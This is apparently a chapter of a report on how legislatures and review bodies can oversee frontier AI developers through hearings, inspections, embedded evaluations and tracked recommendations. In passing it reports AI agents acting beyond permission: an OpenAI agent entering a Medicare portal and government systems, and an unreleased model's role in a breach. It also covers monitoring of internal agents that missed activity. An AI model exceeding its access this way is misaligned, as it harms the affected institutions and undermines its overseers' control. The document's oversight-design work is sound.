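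The format of a hearing also affects how well members can question a witness. When Zuckerberg appeared before the US Senate in 2018, 44 senators had five minutes each, so few of them could pursue an evasive answer. A month later, the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups asked all their questions before he answered any, and he chose which ones to answer. A better format would have two or three members question a company for 20 minutes each and the rest send their questions in writing. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had barristers question some of its witnesses, which would suit a technical dispute, though politicians dislike letting others ask the questions.

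The choice of witnesses can bias an inquiry. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) uses data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It found that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they chose, and that some types of witness provided much more analytical information than others. In Britain, Marc Geddes studied the people who gave oral evidence to select committees in the 2013–14 session. About three-quarters were men, and people based in London were heavily over-represented.

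Companies also influence the witness list, because they usually decide whom to send. News reports of the October hearings in New York, Sydney and London name 11 company witnesses. Only two of them, Orr and Logan Graham, led technical work on safety. Graham runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in the company's models. Most of the others work on policy. They are good at explaining what their employers think of a bill, but a policy director asked about a pass mark can truthfully say they don't know and promise to answer in writing.

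The London evidence also showed that the panel lacked some relevant witnesses. Nobody came from Amazon or Microsoft, two of the largest companies that host copies of AI models, although a developer's ability to switch off a dangerous model depends partly on these hosts. The panel also had nobody who could describe what AI had already done to them. A committee could choose witnesses better by first writing down its questions and then asking who has first-hand knowledge of each answer. The invitation can specify a role, such as the person who signs off a release or the engineer who ran the containment tests. If the company sends somebody else, the chair can begin by asking why.

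## Visiting and inspecting developers

Companies decide whom to send to a hearing, and their witnesses can only describe what they know. A review body that visits a developer can talk to other staff and look at the records behind the witnesses' answers. What it learns depends on whether the visit is a tour the company hosts for legislators, an inspection by people with a legal right to enter, or an embedded assessment lasting weeks or months.

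On a hosted tour, the company usually picks the route, the speakers and the demonstrations. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, for example, visited Google during its inquiry into large language models. A tour can teach members how a developer divides up its work, which documents it keeps and who makes which decisions, so they can ask better questions at the next hearing. It cannot establish that a safeguard works, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a demonstration arranged by the company may still comply at other times. Conversations on a tour do not normally count as formal evidence, so staff who speak frankly may lack the legal protection that witnesses have. Members can avoid this problem by holding a formal hearing during the trip, as the Commons culture committee did in Washington in February 2018 with executives from Facebook, Google and Twitter.

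A right of entry lets inspectors visit without an invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that unannounced inspections are standard in British food hygiene and in food and drug manufacturing. An inspector can establish what state a place was in on a particular day and whether its records match. A committee's power to order people to hand over papers does not include a right to enter a company's offices. Entry alone would also achieve little at an AI developer, because the screens would be locked and the models would be running in data centres elsewhere, often on another company's computers. A useful right of entry would have to include accounts on the developer's systems and staff to explain them.

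Embedded assessors can test safeguards themselves, compare written policies with what staff do, and follow up on anything odd. However, they can do this only for the systems their agreement with the company covers, and the agreement often limits what they can publish.

### How the torture-prevention committee visits prisons

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture inspects prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places where a state holds people against their will. It operates under a 1987 treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. Like a review body, it cannot punish anyone. Its members are independent experts, one for each state in the treaty, and they do not normally join visits to their own country.

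By ratifying the treaty, a state consents in advance to every later visit. The committee notifies the government that it is coming, but it can visit places it has not named, including police stations, without warning. The state can object to a particular time or place only on exceptional grounds, such as national defence or serious disorder in a prison. Once inside, the delegation can go anywhere, interview detainees without guards present, and read custody registers and medical files. If a prisoner describes an injury on a certain night, the delegation can check that account against records of who was on duty and what the doctor wrote.

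The committee then sends the government a report and asks for a written reply, usually within six months. The report remains confidential until the state asks for its publication, which most states do. If a state refuses to cooperate or improve matters, the committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote of its members. It did this in 2017 because Belgium had not guaranteed minimum prison staffing during strikes, and Belgium passed a law on the subject two years later.

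### How the IAEA reviews nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is best known for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 1982, it has also run a separate programme that reviews how safely operators run nuclear power plants.

An IAEA safety review of a nuclear plant starts with an invitation from the government. The agency assembles a team of about a dozen specialists, most of whom work at plants or regulators in other countries. The plant sends them information in advance, and they spend two to three weeks on site reading documents, interviewing staff and watching people work. Each reviewer covers one area, such as maintenance or emergency planning, and discusses the facts with a counterpart at the plant during the visit, so they find mistakes early.

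The team compares the plant with the IAEA's published safety standards. It makes recommendations where the plant falls short, suggests smaller improvements and records good practices that other plants could copy. The IAEA releases the report after 90 days unless the government objects. About 12 to 18 months after the review, a smaller team returns and grades the plant's progress on each problem. The main weakness is that a government can avoid inviting a team to its worst plant.

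### Adapting these methods to a developer

The most useful things to inspect at an AI developer are its records, computer systems and decisions. A prison inspector can learn a lot by opening a cell door. The nearest equivalent at a developer is to pick one alert from the system that monitors its AI agents and find out who read it, how soon, what they decided and whether anything changed afterwards.

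The torture-prevention committee's private interviews would work well at a company. So would its freedom to choose where to go. Visitors could announce their dates but wait until they arrive to name the alerts, decisions and staff they want to see. Advance consent might help even more. A developer could sign an agreement covering every visit for five years, before anyone knows what the visitors will find. It could postpone a visit only for listed reasons, such as a cyberattack in progress, and would have to offer a new date.

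The committee's rule on publication is less suitable for a review body, whose main tool is its public report. Confidentiality may be reasonable in exchange for such wide access to prisons, but a review body should publish by default and let the company remove a few kinds of sensitive detail.

A review body can copy the IAEA's practice of requesting information in advance, discussing the facts early and returning for a follow-up visit, although 12 months is a long wait in this field. The review team is harder to copy. The IAEA's reviewers recognise shortcuts because they run plants themselves, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers read its training code. Former employees and independent evaluators are the nearest substitute. Standards for frontier AI are also much less developed than those for nuclear plants. Reviewers can check whether a company follows its own published safety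 policy, but this favours companies that promise little, so the review report should also point out where a policy is weaker than those of competitors.

### The case for embedded assessments

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model over the internet shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument. But the role of an unreleased model in the breach supports Apollo's claim.

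Charnock and colleagues add that on-site testing can be safer for the company than remote testing. Remote evaluators need passwords or access keys that someone could steal, while evaluators in the office can use the company's own computers under supervision. The researchers also discuss seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before an assessment starts.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Main difficulty |
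|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models do what people intend | These areas leave out others, such as protection against theft of a model |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents together | They will come across trade secrets, some by accident |
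| How long should they stay? | Continuously | Few organisations have enough qualified people |
| When should they investigate more closely? | After serious incidents and major changes | Often only the company knows that one has happened |
| What terms should they agree? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all in advance | Negotiations may be slow |
| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months | More detail means more arguments over what to remove |
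| Who should hear about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | Companies may not volunteer if evaluators can go to the government |

Evaluators should have the same access as the staff who do the company's own risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. The company should grant any further request for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluators that reason. A committee can easily check for equal access by asking what an internal risk assessor can open and whether the evaluator can open it too.

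Under the recommended publication terms, the company sees the report before publication and can remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators control the text and say whether any removal affects their conclusions. The company then publishes its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

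Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned the dates and purpose of the assessment. They think it would make companies more willing to take part. But a review body should not agree to such a clause, because a company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst, and readers might take the bare announcement of an assessment as good news.

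The paper also acknowledges that when assessments are voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in risks bad publicity and lawsuits it could avoid by keeping them out. Australia's joint committee suggested a partial answer for incident reports. Piper Alderman explains that if a company had been obliged to give certain authorities information about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to impose penalties. They could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A similar rule for evaluators' findings would make it less risky for companies to let evaluators in.

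### What developers promised and what they have done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues record more general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. In its final report, Australia's joint committee also wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access".

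Negotiations over the terms were difficult. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October, METR responded by publicly proposing private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

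The table covers five assessments. The three that took place before the autumn were pilots or responses to an incident.

| Assessment | Evaluators on site | Length | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One | Three weeks | METR published its findings, but some context came out without a public note of each omission |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face breach, July and August | A small team | Six days | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
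| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on its monitoring system, 21 July to 11 August | Two | About three weeks | OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories, and METR can criticise the removals |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six | Four months | Apollo will publish reports and can explain the limits on its work |

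These pilots exposed weaknesses. In March, METR discovered that Anthropic's system was failing to monitor some of its agents' activity, and the company fixed the fault within a day of hearing about it. METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a committee hearing probably would not have uncovered it.

The pilots also had serious gaps. The team investigating the breach could not query the model involved, and the team had so much material that it relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers in the other assessment at OpenAI could not disclose what the company had removed from their summary, and they had not verified its statement that it had fixed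 the faults in its working safeguards.

Anthropic's October agreement seems close to what Amodei promised. The company's staff can share information with METR's team much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

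OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is broader but shallower. Besides Apollo, it includes METR, which will run two assessments, and two research groups, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

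Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports Von Arx's objections and OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

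The rule on contacting staff seems the most damaging, because someone with a complaint about management will not want management to know about the conversation beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

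A select committee cannot assess a developer in this depth, but it can use the evaluators' work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the agreement. A committee could therefore invite Apollo and METR to a hearing and ask what they requested, what the company refused and what difference the refusals made. It could also ask OpenAI to share the 61-page report in private.

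Access still depends on the companies' goodwill. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons business committee heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access, and it listed the absence of statutory powers to access models among the ten weaknesses it identified. Because METR took part in four of the five assessments in the table, much of what outsiders know about the inside of these companies depends on the judgement of one small organisation.

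### Grading access and confidence

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though the company can remove material and they can challenge the removals in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which provides employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

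These tiers reflect only how far Anthropic trusts an evaluator. To indicate how far readers can trust an evaluator's conclusions, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. At level four, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

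Brundage and colleagues described level one as the highest level reached in practice in January 2026 and recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach level two soon, which would involve more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels three and four were not yet feasible. METR's October agreement with Anthropic looks like a step towards level two, although it excludes model design and Anthropic chose the evaluator.

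Auditors' access should match the level of confidence they want. Checking that a developer has a policy on internal models takes one document. To conclude that staff follow the policy, auditors need records and interviews. To be sure that nobody has hidden a model from them, they would also need an independent account of how the developer uses its computing power. A committee's report should state which of these sources the committee had. If the committee relied on the developer's own list of models, for example, the report should not say that no others exist.

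### Staged visits, secrets and friendly evaluators

A developer that knows the date and subject of a visit can tidy its files and coach its staff. Charnock and colleagues think truly unannounced visits would be difficult, since the company may need time to vet the visitors and prepare their devices. A review body could complete the vetting and paperwork early, then arrive on any day within an agreed three-month period. It should also rely less on demonstrations, which a company can rehearse in an afternoon, and more on evidence that is hard to stage, such as a year of time-stamped logs. Altering those logs would involve many people and might be a crime.

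A short list should define what the company can protect as trade secrets, such as model designs and customer data. Visitors can read the most sensitive papers on the company's computers in a locked room. European Central Bank inspectors already work much like this, with lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems. Only review body staff who need to know a secret should have access to it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few people at METR can see. If the body and the company disagree about whether something is a secret, an outsider such as a retired judge can decide.

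The visitors can be a security risk too, since a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to hack a committee's staff than a developer. In the summer assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, both evaluators had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. These are reasonable precautions, but escorts should wait outside during interviews. A published report could also help attackers if it described an unfixed weakness. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure periods among its protocols. A review body should set a fixed limit on how long publication can be delayed, perhaps 90 days, so that a company cannot postpone criticism by leaving the weakness unfixed.

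Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months tend to befriend them, and may also want the company to invite them back. The usual safeguards against the resulting bias are rotation and cooling-off periods. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners cannot accept pay from a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. Rotation has the drawback that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. Where too few people are available to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings.

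METR's closeness to Anthropic has not stopped it from criticising the company so far. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, using non-public material, that the report did not adequately support this claim. That is encouraging, but METR wrote the review before six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

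### A visit plan

Suppose a review body with the 14 staff costed earlier wants to know how a developer controls the models it uses only internally. The developer has agreed to a visit, and the body sends three engineers, two investigators and a lawyer for ten working days. The body's members set the scope and adopt the report, but do not need to attend. All the figures below are invented.

| Week | What happens |
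|---|---|
| 1 | The body sends the company the scope, the terms and a list of documents |
| 4 | The company delivers the documents |
| 5 to 7 | Staff read them, send written questions and talk to any outside evaluators who work at the company |
| 8 and 9 | The team visits |
| 13 | The company receives the draft findings of fact and has ten working days to correct them |
| 15 and 16 | Staff check the corrections, and the outside judge settles disputes about secrets |
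| 17 | The committee publishes its report |

Under the terms, if the company withdraws, the body publishes the date, the reason the company gave and any findings it has already checked.

The body asks for documents that already exist, because papers that a company writes for visitors are more likely to flatter it. METR got some useful ones for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, including the full version of the report and a draft review of it by one of Anthropic's own teams. This body requests:

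- the policies on internal use of models, including earlier versions from the past year
- the records of the last five decisions to let staff use a new model
- a list of every alert from the monitoring system in the past year
- reports on incidents and near misses
- any internal criticism of these controls
- a list of the staff who work on them, with their roles

The team holds 24 interviews, each without managers or company lawyers present. It picks eight people for their roles, such as whoever approves internal use and whoever reads alerts at night. It draws another 12 at random from the staff list and leaves four places for people who ask to talk. The random interviews help protect these volunteers, since colleagues who see someone go into the room cannot tell whether that person volunteered. Every interview includes a few standard questions, such as when the person last saw someone ignore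 the policy.

Meanwhile, the engineers check the company's claim that a person reviews every alert within 24 hours. On arrival, they choose 60 alerts at random from the list of 4,000. If reviewers were late with 5% of all alerts, the chance of the sample missing every late one would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. If reviewers were late with only 1%, that chance would be about 55%, and the engineers would need to check about 300 alerts to bring it down to about 5%. They should take the larger sample when checking for a serious kind of failure.

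A random sample from the company's list of incidents is useful only if the list is complete. The engineers therefore also collect 20 incidents from interviews, staff messages and outside reports, and look for each one on the list. If three are missing, that finding is more important than anything in the sample.

According to the draft, reviewers were late with nine of the 60 alerts. The company replies with records showing that three of the nine were alarm tests, which nobody was supposed to review. The engineers check the other 51 alerts, find no tests among them, and change the finding to six of 57, or about 11%. Because the sample is small, the report also gives a plausible range for the true share, from 5% to 21%. The company also wants to delete a sentence saying that nobody reviewed alerts on Sundays, which it calls a security risk because an attacker could choose to strike on a Sunday.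 The judge agrees to delay publishing the sentence until the company has changed its rota, for at most 90 days, and the report notes that one finding will be published later.

The earlier rule on drafts applies here too, so the company sees a draft without recommendations and the body publishes the company's comments beside the final text. The report should list every document or interview that the company refused and show what changed between the draft and the final version. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of the February risk report, with an account of the differences. Readers could then see whether the company had corrected the reviewers' facts or softened their conclusions.

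## Reporting, following up and judging whether the oversight worked

After the hearings and visits, members have to agree on a report. In a House of Commons committee, staff draft it in the chair's name, and members go through the draft in private, paragraph by paragraph. Any member can propose an amendment. If members disagree, they vote, and the chair votes only to break a tie. The committee publishes the votes in its formal minutes, so outsiders can see who voted to remove a sentence.

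The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee finished *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November 2026 and published it eight days later. Labour has seven of the committee's 11 seats, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats have two each, so the Labour members could have passed the report alone. They still had good reason to want the other four votes, because it is harder for a minister to dismiss criticism as party politics when members of the minister's own party and the opposition both support it.

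Governments also have reason to welcome a report that all parties back, because it gives them policies with support across the electorate. Monk suggests in *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports* that ministers know what their own supporters want but are less sure which policies have that wider support.

A split can also distract from everything else in a report. In 2012 the Commons culture committee reported on phone hacking at Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. Members of all parties agreed that three of his former executives had misled them, but they voted 6–4 for a sentence calling Murdoch unfit to run a major international company. All four opponents were Conservatives. One of them, Louise Mensch, complained that the sentence had made the report partisan, and much of the news coverage was about the vote. (Agreement did not make the rest of the report right either.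 Four years later, the Commons Privileges Committee upheld part of the finding against two of the executives and cleared the third.)

Members can reach unanimity too easily, by picking a subject nobody minds about or by cutting every sentence that somebody dislikes. Monk measured agreement as the percentage of a committee's members who supported the main report without adding comments. The average was 99% for committees of Australia's House of Representatives, yet the government accepted only 22% of their recommendations. Many of its replies listed things it was already doing, which Monk takes as some evidence that the committees were choosing safe inquiries.

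### What dissenting reports do

Members of a Commons committee cannot publish a minority report. A member who disagrees can propose an alternative draft. If the other members reject it, the draft appears in the formal minutes, which few people will read. Australian committees attach dissenting reports and additional comments to the main report.

In the Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry into adopting AI, the majority's first recommendation was dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). In *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds agreed that governing AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but they wanted rules that protected security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without infringing on the opportunities AI offered. Readers can see that the two senators took the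 subject seriously but disagreed with the majority about how far to regulate.

The most useful dissents give ministers a specific alternative. According to Piper Alderman, Senator David Pocock's dissent to the 2026 report recommended leaving copyright law unchanged for three years while the government enforced existing protections. He also wanted AI companies to have to seek permission, and opposed any system that required creators to opt out. Ministers can adopt or reject these proposals, and later readers can judge whether he was right.

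A review body could make dissent less damaging by voting separately on its findings of fact and its recommendations. Members who disagree about whether to create a new regulator may well agree on when OpenAI discovered its agent in the Medicare portal and when it told the government. If the report records that members were unanimous on the dates and split only on the remedy, the company cannot use their disagreement to cast doubt on the dates.

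### Writing a recommendation that someone can check

According to the Australian Academy of Science, the 2026 committee recommended that the government consider ways to share the economic gains from AI companies and data centres with the wider community. The government could fulfil this recommendation by having an official write a two-page memo and a minister read it, and nobody outside government could show that it hadn't considered the matter.

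A recommendation is easier to check if it names one addressee, one action, a date and the evidence that would show the action was complete. The committee could have modelled this recommendation on the academy's own proposal for a levy.

> By 30 June 2027, the Treasurer publishes estimates of what at least three methods of sharing these gains would raise, including a levy on AI companies' revenue, and announces which of them, if any, the government will adopt.

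The government could still reject them all, but it would have to do so in public. Recommendations to developers can take the same form. The dates and the time limit below are placeholders.

> From 1 March 2027, OpenAI notifies the government concerned within 72 hours of first suspecting that one of its agents has entered a government system without permission. By 1 September 2027, OpenAI gives the committee's staff the date of each suspicion and notification, and the staff check a random sample against the company's logs.

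Putting each action in its own recommendation also helps. When Monk graded government responses, he needed a category for recommendations where ministers had accepted some but not all of the parts. Readers learn very little from a "partial" acceptance, because it can cover just the easiest tenth of a proposal.

The drawback of checkable wording is that a committee that wants a good record may end up asking mostly for documents, because it is easy to verify that a policy has been published. OpenAI could meet the 72-hour limit every time while its agents kept getting into government systems. A report should therefore also state the purpose of each recommendation, so that whoever follows it up can check whether the action achieved it.

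### What the studies of committees found

For the main British study, Meg Russell and Meghan Benton worked with House of Commons staff to follow seven departmental committees from 1997 to 2010, and conducted more than 50 interviews with people in parliament and government. The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* gives their main results. They estimated that select committees produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in those years, with about 19,000 recommendations and conclusions aimed at central government, or roughly 13 per report.

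The government accepted about 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar share. These were not necessarily the same recommendations, since ministers can break a promise or later adopt something they rejected. Calls for small changes succeeded more often than calls for large ones, but about a third of the recommendations for significant policy change also succeeded. That is more than one might expect from committees that cannot compel ministers, although some of those changes may have happened anyway.

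Russell and Benton also identified seven kinds of influence that acceptance rates leave out. Committees contributed to public debate, drew evidence together, and led ministers to give some subjects higher priority by drawing attention to them. They acted as brokers, improving transparency within and between departments. They also held ministers and officials to account, exposed failures, and made people in government afraid of exposure. The October 2026 hearing in London is an example of exposure, because officials admitted in public that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Anyone drafting a bill can use that admission, whatever happens to the committee's recommendations.

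Monk's Australian study used a random sample of 76 reports that committees published between the 2001 and 2004 elections, excluding reports that did not ask the government to do anything new. Only 54 had received a government response when he collected his data, around three years or more after the reports appeared. The government had accepted at least one recommendation from 48 of the 76 reports (63.2%), and the average acceptance rate per report was 35.2%.

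He then used regression to estimate how each feature of a report changed its chance of having at least one recommendation accepted, holding the other features constant. He estimated a 76% chance for his base case, which was a report by a joint committee of both houses with four recommendations, little press coverage and ten of 12 members in agreement.

| Change to the base case | Estimated chance of at least one acceptance |
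|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| All 12 members agree | 93% |
| Only eight of 12 agree | 43% |
| Eight recommendations | 90% |
| Two recommendations | 64% |
| Heavy press coverage | 96% |
| An inquiry into terrorism | 27% |
| A House of Representatives committee | 17% |
| A Senate committee with an opposition majority | 14% |

Agreement among members had one of the most statistically reliable effects in Monk's model, which supports seeking unanimity. But this doesn't prove that agreement persuades ministers. Members may agree more easily on modest proposals, which ministers also accept more easily. The model could not fully separate these explanations because it treated all recommendations as equally important.

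Reports with more recommendations were more likely to have at least one accepted, because ministers had more chances to find something they liked. Among reports with at least one acceptance, however, longer lists from House committees and from inquiries into administration had lower acceptance rates. Australia's joint committee made 46 recommendations, but Bob Charles, who chaired the public accounts committee, worried about any draft with more than 12 because he thought the important ones would "get lost in the flood".

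Britain's Public Accounts Committee, which examines how the government spends money, has the highest acceptance rate in any of these studies. Elston and Zhang report that departments formally accept nearly 90% of its recommendations, compared with about 40% for other departmental committees. The National Audit Office does its research, and the committee holds the top official in each department personally responsible for that department's spending. The Treasury often supports the committee because both want value for money. The committee mostly leaves policy alone and asks whether departments carried it out well, so ministers can usually agree without changing their minds about anything important.

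### How a higher acceptance rate can mean less effect

The political scientist Thomas Caygill, who studied how Westminster committees review laws already in force, suggests that committees may weaken their recommendations to get them accepted. A committee judged by its acceptance rate can raise that rate by asking for less.

Suppose two committees make 20 recommendations each. Committee A asks ministers to continue 12 things they are already doing and to make eight small changes. Committee B asks for 20 changes, several of them large. An outside assessor gives one point for each small change carried out and ten points for each large one.

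| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| Accepted | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| Accepted, counting only requests for something new | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| New changes carried out | 4 small | 2 small, 3 large |
| Points | 4 | 32 |

Committee B has eight times Committee A's effect but less than half its acceptance rate. Monk excluded requests to continue existing policy for this reason. His correction, shown in the third row, narrows the gap, but Committee A still looks better. Even if ministers had already been planning two of Committee B's three large changes, it would deserve credit for 12 points, three times Committee A's total.

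Acceptance rates can also make a committee look less effective than it is. Monk counted a recommendation as rejected if the department was "already" doing it, even if the inquiry had prompted the department to fix the problem before the report came out. He admits the rule is arbitrary, but says he had no consistent way to tell when an inquiry had prompted the change.

### Accepting a recommendation and carrying it out

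In 2010 the Commons called on the government to make sure departments carried out the Public Accounts Committee recommendations they had accepted. The Treasury has published progress reports since 2012. Elston and Zhang followed 524 accepted actions from the 2010–12 session through 14 of these reports, up to November 2020. Departments reported that they had completed 93.7%. They had withdrawn their acceptance of 2.7%, events or newer reports had superseded 1.5%, and departments had given no update on another 1.5%. One action was still in progress.

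The departments assessed their own progress, and Elston and Zhang found signs that some had done so too generously. In 2011 the committee asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets for social care and to develop a complaints process. The department accepted the recommendation but changed its target date three times. When it reported the action as complete, it had dropped the promised appeals system and offered only to do more work on appeals by 2020. The environment department closed a recommendation on publishing information about flood planning by pointing to material that was already public.

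The dates were unreliable too. Only 110 of the 524 actions had both a target date and a completion date, and departments finished about two-thirds of those within a year of the original target. Elston and Zhang recommend a fixed publication schedule, exact completion dates, limits on changing targets and Treasury rules on when a department may call an action complete. A review body could go further by deciding for itself when a recommendation is complete.

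### The American transport safety board

The US National Transportation Safety Board is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Like a review body, it cannot make rules or fine anyone, so its influence depends on its recommendations. It addresses each one to a named recipient, such as a government agency, company, trade association or union, and gives it a number that anyone can look up in a public database.

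The law gives the transport secretary 90 days to reply in writing to the board's recommendations. Companies have no such duty, but the board asks them to reply as well. It then assesses each reply and gives the recommendation a status, such as open with an "acceptable" or "unacceptable" response. The board closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has done what it asked or found another way to achieve the same result. It can also close one as unacceptable, which leaves a permanent public record that the recipient refused. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than four-fifths of its recommendations.

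The system can keep a proposal active for decades. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board's investigators first called for technology that automatically stops trains. Congress made the technology compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020. Anyone calculating the board's success rate in 2000 would have counted this recommendation as a failure.

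Tesla's case shows how little public tracking can do when a company ignores it. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the board asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and to better detect whether drivers were paying attention. Five replied. At a public meeting in February 2020, the board's chairman pointed out that Tesla had not replied in 881 days. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks on drivers' attention, after an investigation by the road safety regulator, which can order recalls.

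Given the board's record, an AI review body should track its recommendations to companies as publicly as those to ministers. It should also pass any that a company ignores to a regulator, if there is one. The following rules adapt the board's system.

> Every recommendation has a number, one addressee, a date and a description of the evidence that would show it is complete. The addressee has 60 days to reply, and the committee publishes the reply or records that none arrived. Every six months, the committee's staff grade each recommendation as awaiting reply, on course, off course, done, done another way, refused or overtaken by events. An addressee that disputes a grade can publish its reasons beside it. Only the committee can close a recommendation, by vote.

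Keeping such a register takes staff time, which is another argument for short reports. If each recommendation is graded twice a year and each grading takes two working days, 46 recommendations would take 184 days a year, nearly one employee's whole working year, while 12 would take 48 days.

### What the 2026 reports recommended

In *Guardrails for growth*, the business committee argues that closing the ten gaps in Britain's safeguards may require a combination of five approaches: targeted legislation on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment, suspend services, and require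 independent checks of developers' safety claims.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a bill and a regulator two months earlier, but designed them around the people AI affects. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* gives subliminal techniques and some uses of biometric data as examples, and reports that the committee wants public consultation on the details. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for more serious risks. The regulator could write codes of practice and impose sanctions.

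The 46 Australian recommendations cover frontier safety, data centres, copyright, workplace monitoring, the labelling of AI-generated content and the government's own use of AI. For frontier developers, the committee wants active risk monitoring, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing. It also asked the government to examine how chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice fit with the rules for those professions.

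### What governments have done since

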